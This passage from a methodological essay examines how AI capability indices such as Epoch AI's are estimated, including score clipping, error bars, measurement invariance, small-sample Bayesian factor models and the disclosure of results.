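| 145.4 | 50% | ±1.9 | 50% | ±5.0 | ±1.8 |
| 155.4 | 89% | ±3.1 | 69% | ±5.4 | ±2.7 |
| 162 | 97% | ±5.6 | 79% | ±6.1 | ±4.1 |
| 174 | 99.8% | ±19 | 91% | ±8.6 | ±7.9 |

When a system scores near 50% on ARC-AGI, that score provides almost all the information about its capability, and adding WeirdML narrows the error bar only from ±1.9 to ±1.8. At 97%, the error bar from ARC-AGI alone is ±5.6. Above a capability of about 163, WeirdML becomes the more informative of the two, because its shallower curve has not yet flattened. At 174, neither benchmark is very informative. The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate at the extremes, where the real uncertainty is lopsided.

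An evaluator with money for only a few tests should therefore choose steep benchmarks on which the new system is likely to score near 50%. Four benchmarks like ARC-AGI, with scores near 50%, would give an uncertainty of ±1.0 if their noise is independent.

The table also treats the slopes, difficulties and noise as known. To include their uncertainty, the evaluator can take a few thousand posterior draws from the large fit, each of which gives a different set of curves. The evaluator then estimates the new system's capability with each set and pools the results. Epoch AI instead refits everything whenever new data arrive, which it says can slightly shift a system's score even if nobody has tested that system again.

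### The effect of clipping perfect scores

A beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 100%, so Epoch AI clips all scores to between 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. This choice affects the results, according to *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026), which appeared two weeks after the new method.

On ARC-AGI's curve, reading a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% raises the capability implied by that score alone from 145.4 + 4.60/0.21 = 167.3 to 145.4 + 6.91/0.21 = 178.3, a difference of 11 points. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, the difference would be 29 points.

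The beta distribution reduces the effect of the clipping point, because it allows scores to fall some way from the curve. With a noise of 0.10, the capability that makes the ARC-AGI score most probable is 162.7 if the score is recorded as 99% and 166.5 if it is recorded as 99.9%. Other benchmarks reduce the effect further. If they alone give an estimate of 162 ± 2, the combined estimate is 162.1 with clipping at 99% and 163.0 with clipping at 99.9%. If ARC-AGI's noise were 0.05, the two combined estimates would be 163.2 and 165.1. The estimate would move more for a system with several perfect scores, and clipping also affects the estimated slopes.

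Clipping can make a perfect score lower the estimate for a very strong system. Suppose other benchmarks put a system at 174 ± 3. With a noise of 0.10, the model then gives a probability of more than 80% that its ARC-AGI score will be above 99.9%. If the system answers everything correctly, Epoch AI's rule records 99.9%, which is slightly below the model's prediction, so the estimate drops to about 172.6.

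The problem arises because the model treats the clipped value as an exact measurement. A perfect score sets only a lower limit on the true success rate, and that limit depends on the length of the test. A system with a true success rate of 97% answers all the questions on a 100-question test correctly about 5% of the time. Modelling the number of correct answers would account for this. Recording a perfect score as "99.9% or higher" would also account for it, since greater capability can only make that result more likely.

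### Anthropic's internal version

A developer can add its own private tests to a public scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an internal version of the index that covers about 300 systems, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. This version uses the original fit, not the Bayesian one.

Few systems and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones. In the earlier example, with a noise of 0.10, a single shared system would determine the 36-point gap between the two benchmarks only to within ±8.3 points, and a dozen would determine it to within ±2.4. An error in the link shifts all the internal benchmarks together. This can distort comparisons between Claude and other developers' systems but has much less effect on comparisons between Claude systems tested on the same internal benchmarks. Anthropic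 uses its scores to track the progress of its own systems and says the scores are not directly comparable to the public ones.

Anthropic computed error bars by refitting the model 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95% of the results. These bars are probably too narrow. If the score were a plain average over benchmarks, its standard deviation across these subsamples would be only half its standard error, because any two subsamples share most of their benchmarks. The bars would then need to be twice as wide to show how much the score depends on which benchmarks were available.

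The error bars on Claude Mythos Preview's capability estimate were large because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic compared the pace of improvement before and after three possible turning points and found that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the turning point. Anthropic was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have made the new system look stronger or weaker.

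The lack of hard benchmarks is one reason to look for other measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses ECI trends alongside pretraining loss, which measures how well a system predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss can be measured without benchmarks, but it leaves out gains from later reinforcement learning.

### Is a five-point lead larger than the uncertainty?

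Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the public index in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the score in *The Epoch Brief* two days after the model's release. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, five points is about four months of progress.

Judging whether the five-point lead is real requires the uncertainty of the difference between the two scores. Claude Fable 5's interval from before the switch suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points for a frontier system. If both scores had that uncertainty and their errors were independent, the difference would have a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 points, and the lead would be about 1.8 standard deviations.

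| Standard deviation of each score | Probability that Fable 5.2 is more capable |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 96% |
| 3 points | 88% |
| 4 points | 81% |

The lower rows may be closer to the truth, because few benchmarks are hard enough to place a system at 174. The published scores are also rounded, so the gap could be anything from four to six points. Across that range, the probability in the first row goes from 92% to 98%.

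Checking whether the two error bars overlap would be misleading. With standard deviations of 2, the 90% intervals are roughly 171 to 177 and 166 to 172, which overlap even though the probability of a real lead is 96%.

The errors in the two systems' scores are also correlated, because both scores depend on the same curves and the same two anchors. Some errors therefore raise or lower both scores together and cancel in the difference. Counting the share of posterior draws in which one system is ahead accounts for this automatically. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Under a normal approximation, the first gap is about 0.6 standard deviations of the difference and the second is about 2.3.

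A record-holder's score is also more likely to be too high than too low, because errors that raise a system's score make it more likely to rank first. A flat prior does not correct for this. All these probabilities concern positions on the index, and they do not establish whether its intervals have any meaning outside it.

### Measurement invariance

Everything so far assumes measurement invariance, meaning that each benchmark has the same slope and difficulty for every group of systems. Without it, curves learned from older systems can place a new one too high or too low on the scale.

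The assumption already fails to some degree. Ho and colleagues found that Claude systems did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini systems showed the opposite pattern. In *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* (2026), Alexander Barry, who now runs the index, describes separate indices for single domains. In these, Claude systems consistently do better at software engineering than other systems. The second dimension in Epoch AI's data, described earlier, also suggests that the assumption doesn't fully hold.

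The choice of benchmarks can therefore decide which system is ahead. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. (These figures predate Fable 5.2. Astra's overall score later rose to 169.)

Suppose a new system's training makes one benchmark ten points easier for it than for other systems of equal capability. If that benchmark supplies a quarter of the information about the system's position on the scale, its score on the scale will be about 2.5 points too high. If all its published results come from such benchmarks, its score will be ten points too high, and the error bar will be no wider. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may optimise for particular benchmarks and may publish only their best results.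 Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards help with selective publication, but they do not help if a system was trained for the benchmarks themselves.

An evaluator can look for violations by estimating the system's capability twice, from two different kinds of benchmark. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 2, a ten-point disagreement would be 3.5 standard deviations of the difference, which is unlikely to happen by chance. A three-point disagreement would be unremarkable, even though it is more than half of Fable 5.2's lead. Letting the new system have its own difficulty on every benchmark would not solve the problem, because those difficulties could then explain its scores perfectly at any level of capability, and the scores would no longer place it on the scale.

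A new kind of system might violate the assumption more severely, as people did when they were added to the index in the four-axis refit described earlier. If an AI system had a similarly unfamiliar mix of strengths, the evaluator could at least notice that the model predicted its scores poorly. But if a system could search the web for answers during every test, all the benchmarks might become ten points easier for it. Its scores would match those of an ordinary system ten points more capable, and the evaluator would need tests whose answers are not online to tell the two apart.

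## Testing whether the estimates can be trusted

Burnell and colleagues cite *On Using Bayesian Methods to Address Small Sample Problems* (McNeish, 2016) for their claim that Bayesian methods cope better with small samples, but the paper supports only part of that claim. McNeish agrees that Bayesian methods are better equipped for small samples because they do not rely on large-sample theory. However, the paper's simulations show that default or diffuse priors can give more biased estimates than conventional methods.

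### Simulations with 30 to 50 cases

Lee and Song found in 2004 that Bayesian estimation needs fewer cases per estimated parameter than maximum likelihood, according to *Bayesian Mediation Analysis with Latent Variables at Small Sample Sizes* (Miočević, 2018). But with six systems and eight benchmarks, there are only about 0.4 systems per parameter, counting eight loadings and eight residual variances.

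Bayesian methods are better at returning a possible answer. Lüdtke, Ulitzsch and Robitzsch (2021), in *A Comparison of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, simulated two correlated factors, each measured by three tests with loadings of 0.5. With 30 cases and a true correlation of 0.3 between the factors, ordinary maximum likelihood converged in only 54.5% of the data sets. Bayesian estimation avoids these failures if the priors rule out impossible values. Maximum likelihood also converged every time once they restricted it to possible values, but up to 22% of its solutions then lay on the boundary, for example with a correlation of exactly 1.

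Accuracy depends on the true value. The table shows results for 30 cases from a simpler version of the model, in which all loadings are equal and every possible value has the same prior probability. Typical error is the root mean squared error, which combines bias with variation between samples.

| True correlation between factors | Bias, restricted maximum likelihood | Bias, posterior mean | Typical error, restricted maximum likelihood | Typical error, posterior mean |
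|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | −0.13 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | −0.07 | −0.28 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

A flat prior on a correlation between −1 and 1 has a mean of zero, so it pulls the posterior mean towards zero. This pull makes the estimate more stable, but it improves accuracy only when the true correlation is low and reduces it when the correlation is high. Abilities of AI systems tend to be highly correlated, so flat priors may make the Bayesian estimate worse for an analyst who fits several factors.

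These results help explain a dispute about the evidence. Smid, McNeish and colleagues (2020) reviewed many simulation studies in *Bayesian Versus Frequentist Estimation for Structural Equation Models in Small Sample Contexts* and concluded that diffuse default priors can cause severe bias, often more than conventional methods do, and that only prior information reduces it. Zitzmann, Lüdtke and colleagues (2021) replied in *On the performance of Bayesian approaches in small samples* that variability matters too, since a biased estimate that varies less can be closer to the truth on average. In the table, the posterior mean is always more biased but has the smaller typical error in three rows out of four.

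An accurate prior can greatly reduce estimation error. In the full model with 30 cases and a true correlation of 0.3, Lüdtke and colleagues centred the prior on the true value and gave it a nominal weight of three observations. The typical error fell to 41% of the error under restricted maximum likelihood. Despite its nominal weight, the prior carried about as much information as all 30 cases, because its standard deviation was 0.39 and the maximum likelihood estimates varied by 0.41 between samples. An evaluator doesn't know the true value and so cannot deliberately centre a prior on it, but Lüdtke and colleagues report that mildly wrong priors can also stabilise estimates.

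Interval coverage, the share of samples in which an interval contains the true value, is a separate problem. van Erp, Mulder and Oberski (2018), in *Prior sensitivity analysis in default Bayesian structural equation modeling*, tested nine default priors on a well-known model of industrialisation and democracy, with samples of 35 to 500. With 35 cases, they found:

- Maximum likelihood had the least bias, although 53.9% of its solutions across the simulation contained a Heywood case. Its 95% intervals covered the true value too rarely for 19 of the variances.
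- Priors built from the maximum likelihood estimates gave small errors but poor coverage. One version covered too rarely for 14 variances and 13 other parameters.
- A flat prior on the variances gave intervals that were too wide for 11 variances.
- Inverse-gamma priors with both parameters close to zero sometimes had a mean squared error more than 55 times that of maximum likelihood.

No default prior was consistently best. Estimation using the prior proportional to 1/θ almost never converged with 150 cases or fewer, which fits the earlier argument that the posterior under this prior concentrates at zero.

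The smallest samples in these studies are 30, 35 and, for Sterzinger and colleagues, 50, which is five to eight times as many cases as in a table of six systems. The gap is larger for correlations, because the precision of Fisher's z grows with *n* − 3, which is 27 for 30 cases and 3 for six.

AI benchmarks have high loadings, which make total scores more reliable. Three tests with loadings of 0.5 give a total score with a reliability of 0.50, while three with loadings of 0.9 give 0.93. Preacher and MacCallum (2002), in *Exploratory Factor Analysis in Behavior Genetics Research*, found that small samples can recover the factor structure if communalities are high, the model is nearly correct and there are few factors. De Winter and colleagues (2009), mentioned earlier, found a similar result for samples below 50, which is often regarded as the minimum for exploratory factor analysis. Six systems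 on typical benchmarks may meet the conditions on communalities and number of factors, but they are too few to show whether the model is nearly correct.

### A recovery test for the planned table

Since published simulations use different models and more cases, the analyst should run one that matches the planned score table:

1. Choose true loadings, residual variances and capabilities, using larger leaderboards as a guide.
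2. Simulate a score table with the planned benchmarks, question counts and empty cells.
3. Fit the planned model with the planned priors.
4. Record whether each 95% interval contains the true value, how many pairs of systems are in the right order, and how much narrower each posterior is than its prior.
5. Repeat this at least 500 times each for 5, 10 and 20 systems.

With 500 tables, an interval whose real coverage is 95% will usually score between 93% and 97%.

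The true values must not come from the model's own prior, because the test would then check only the software, as simulation-based calibration does. The table below shows why this matters, using a simplified calculation for one loading. The calculation uses the prior suggested earlier (mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.2) and assumes that the analyst knows the capabilities and the residual variance.

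| Systems | Reduction in variance from prior to posterior (true loading 0.9) | Coverage if the true loading is 0.9 | Coverage if it is 0.5 | Coverage if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 99% | 92% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 98% | 90% | 38% |
| 20 | 80% | 97% | 90% | 57% |

With five systems, more than half of the prior's variance remains even in this favourable case. If the variance fell by close to zero, the posterior would be almost the same as the prior. Coverage is excellent when the prior is roughly right, but the 95% interval contains a true loading of 0.3 only 19% of the time. A loading that low is plausible for a benchmark that nearly every frontier system has mastered, so the test should include some low loadings.

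The analyst should check coverage for differences between systems as well as for single factor scores. If the intercepts have flat priors, the observed scores contain no information about the systems' average capability, because raising every capability and lowering the intercepts to match leaves all predictions unchanged. The posterior for that average is therefore the same as its prior, with a standard deviation of 0.45 for five systems and 0.22 for twenty. This uncertainty widens the interval for each factor score but cancels when the analyst compares two systems.

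A plain average of the standardised scores is the baseline for judging the factor model's ranking. If eight benchmarks each have a loading of 0.9, this average puts about 95% of pairs of systems in the right order, however many systems there are. Six systems form 15 pairs, so on average about one pair is wrong. If the systems' capabilities vary only half as much, as they might at the frontier, the average orders just under 90% of pairs correctly. A factor model that orders fewer pairs correctly than the plain average is adding noise through its estimated weights.

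The analyst should then simulate data that violate the model's assumptions. For example, two systems could be near-copies, coding and office work could depend on a shared ability beyond the general factor, or one system could have trained on a benchmark's questions. If coverage falls sharply in a case that seems realistic, the planned intervals are too narrow.

### Checks on the real scores

With real scores, the true capabilities are unknown, but the analyst can hide some scores and try to predict them. Take recall in the invented table. To predict one system's score, the analyst fits a straight line to the other five systems, relating their recall to their average standardised score on the other seven benchmarks. Repeating this for all six systems gives these typical errors:

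| Prediction of recall based on | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average recall of the other five systems | 8.2 |
| Plain average of the other seven benchmarks | 4.4 |
| Maths alone | 4.1 |

The plain average roughly halves the error, which is evidence that the benchmarks share useful information. But the maths score alone does about as well, since the difference between 4.4 and 4.1 is too small to matter with only six predictions. This check therefore gives no reason to prefer a more elaborate summary. The analyst should repeat it for every benchmark and compare the factor model with all three simple methods.

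A plain average is hard to beat because the gain from ideal weights is small. Suppose four of eight benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and the other four have loadings of 0.6. An analyst who knew these loadings exactly would rank 93% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 91% for the plain average. With six systems, errors in the estimated loadings could easily cancel that gain. In Maimon and colleagues' data, the plain average also tracked people's votes better than the factor scores did.

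A factor model is worth using if it predicts hidden scores better than the plain average does, or if it predicts them about equally well and also provides something the average lacks, such as intervals with good coverage or a fair treatment of empty cells. If the table is complete and the evaluator only wants a ranking, the plain average is enough.

The analyst can also use the six refits described earlier, each leaving out one system, to test the intervals. In each refit, the analyst uses the loadings estimated from five systems to predict each of the sixth system's scores from its other scores. About 90% of the actual scores should fall within the 90% prediction intervals. The six refits give 48 predictions, but the eight for one system tend to be wrong together, so the evidence is closer to six cases than to 48. The analyst should leave out related systems together, because keeping a close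 relative in the data makes the prediction too easy.

The analyst should also check whether leaving out a system changes the order of the others. In the invented table, the plain average gives the same order whichever system is left out. If the factor model's order changes, its weights probably depend too much on one system.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating the measurement gives nearly the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. For *I* tests with equal loadings λ, Lüdtke and colleagues give the reliability of the total score as

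reliability = λ² / (λ² + (1 − λ²)/I)

Eight benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 have a combined reliability of 0.97. Reliability is how consistently the benchmarks measure whatever they share, which may be only partly general capability.

For example, suppose some developers train their systems on exam-style questions more than others do, and this training raises scores on every benchmark. If capability and the amount of this training are unrelated and contribute equally to the shared factor, the total score still has a reliability of 0.97, but its correlation with capability is only about 0.70. If the training had a stronger effect, the loadings would rise and the intervals would narrow, but the estimates would be less valid.

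Predicting scores on a held-out benchmark cannot detect this problem if practice helps on that benchmark too. Kearns's held-out tasks have this limitation because they all came from one collection of puzzles. Better evidence of validity would come from work with a different format, such as real software projects or scientific tasks that no developer had seen. If the factor scores predict success on that work, they measure more than skill at benchmarks.

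Reliability estimates can also improve the model. *Alleviating Estimation Problems in Small Sample Structural Equation Modeling* (Ulitzsch, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2023) compares Bayesian and constrained maximum likelihood estimation with methods that fix the reliability beforehand. Fixing reliability in this way might suit benchmarks, because repeated runs provide outside information about noise.

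### Errors that no interval includes

A credible interval covers only the uncertainty described by the model. Several common problems lie outside it.

Contaminated test data can inflate the capability estimate. If a system has memorised 10% of the questions and would otherwise score 60%, it scores 64%. On the invented maths benchmark, those four extra points look like 0.28 units of capability. A leak of this size on all eight benchmarks would shift the estimate by more than its standard deviation of 0.17 without widening the interval.

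Selective reporting also raises scores. If a developer tries five equally good prompts and publishes the best result, the score is too high by about 1.2 times the standard deviation between prompts. If that standard deviation is two points, the score is about 2.3 points too high. Leaving out benchmarks on which the system scored poorly has a similar effect, and a model that treats empty cells as missing at random cannot correct for it.

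Differences in prompting and tools can affect every benchmark at once. One developer may let its system run code, use a long reasoning budget and retry failed tasks, while an outside evaluator gives a rival system a single short attempt. The factor model then counts the whole difference in scores as a difference in capability. Testing all systems under the same conditions makes the comparison fairer, but a common setup may still suit one system better than another.

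The choice of benchmarks can affect the estimates even when every score is accurate. One AI system can lead on a broad set of benchmarks while another leads on a set limited to software engineering, as happened with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The analyst can refit the factor model with plausible alternative sets and report the range of results.

For the other problems, the analyst can add a judgement-based error to the uncertainty of each system's estimate. If the statistical standard deviation is 0.17 and the analyst thinks hidden differences in testing could add another 0.20, the total is √(0.17² + 0.20²) = 0.26. The 0.20 is only a judgement, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that these differences have no effect.

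### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

A more basic objection, put forward in August 2026, is that AI capability has "no good y-axis". A graph of progress needs a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does for temperature. Benchmark scores lack this property. If three successive systems score 50%, 70% and 88%, progress seems to slow when measured in percentage points (gains of 20 and then 18) but to speed up when measured in log-odds (gains of 0.8 and then 1.1).

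Item response models fix one of these scales by assumption. Epoch AI's index assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. If the true curves have different shapes, the scores still roughly rank the systems, but the distances between systems are no longer determined. Critics see no reason why the curves for chess puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks should all have the same shape.

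Benchmark design is another difficulty, because researchers build new benchmarks to separate the systems available at the time. According to the argument, benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many test the kind of reasoning that newer systems were trained for. The index's acceleration in 2024 might therefore come partly from the tests. The model does estimate steepness, but its correction assumes a common curve.

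Other measures have the same weakness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a system completes half the time. This rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability directly, that one release would be a larger advance than everything before it, but on a logarithmic scale it is only 1.3 doublings.

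One reply is that the objection should make testable predictions. An analyst could refit the index with different curves, use only benchmarks older than the system being scored, or let newer benchmarks have a different typical steepness, and see whether the 2024 acceleration remains. The critic expects that it mostly would, but does not think this would settle the matter, because the data alone cannot separate a change in the tests from a change in the systems. But if the acceleration disappeared, that would be strong evidence against it.

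Another reply is that useful measurement can begin without a perfect scale. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and scientists improved them alongside the theory of heat. The critic accepts the comparison but points out that AI measures disagree far more than thermometers did and have few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water. In the meantime, the critic recommends discussing specific effects, such as security incidents or economic value.

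The objection applies most strongly to claims about the pace of progress, and much less to comparisons between systems. Stretching a finished scale changes the gaps between scores but not their order, so the probability that system F is more capable than system E stays the same. Refitting the model with a different curve could still change the benchmarks' weights and reverse the order of two systems with similar scores. An evaluator with six systems should therefore emphasise pairwise probabilities, and should not treat equal gaps in factor scores as equal gains in ability.

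### What to disclose

A report of a general capability estimate should include:

- The full score table, with the source, number of questions, number of runs, prompt, tools and reasoning setting for each score.
- The systems and benchmarks that the evaluator left out, the reasons, and any known family relations.
- The model, the score scale and every prior, with the evidence behind each prior.
- Any Heywood cases, failed chains or alternative solutions, and how the results change with narrower and wider priors.
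- The results of the recovery test for the actual number of systems.
- The plain average beside the factor scores, and the errors of both in predicting hidden scores.
- The probability that each system is more capable than the next.
- Known problems that the intervals do not cover, with a rough size for each.
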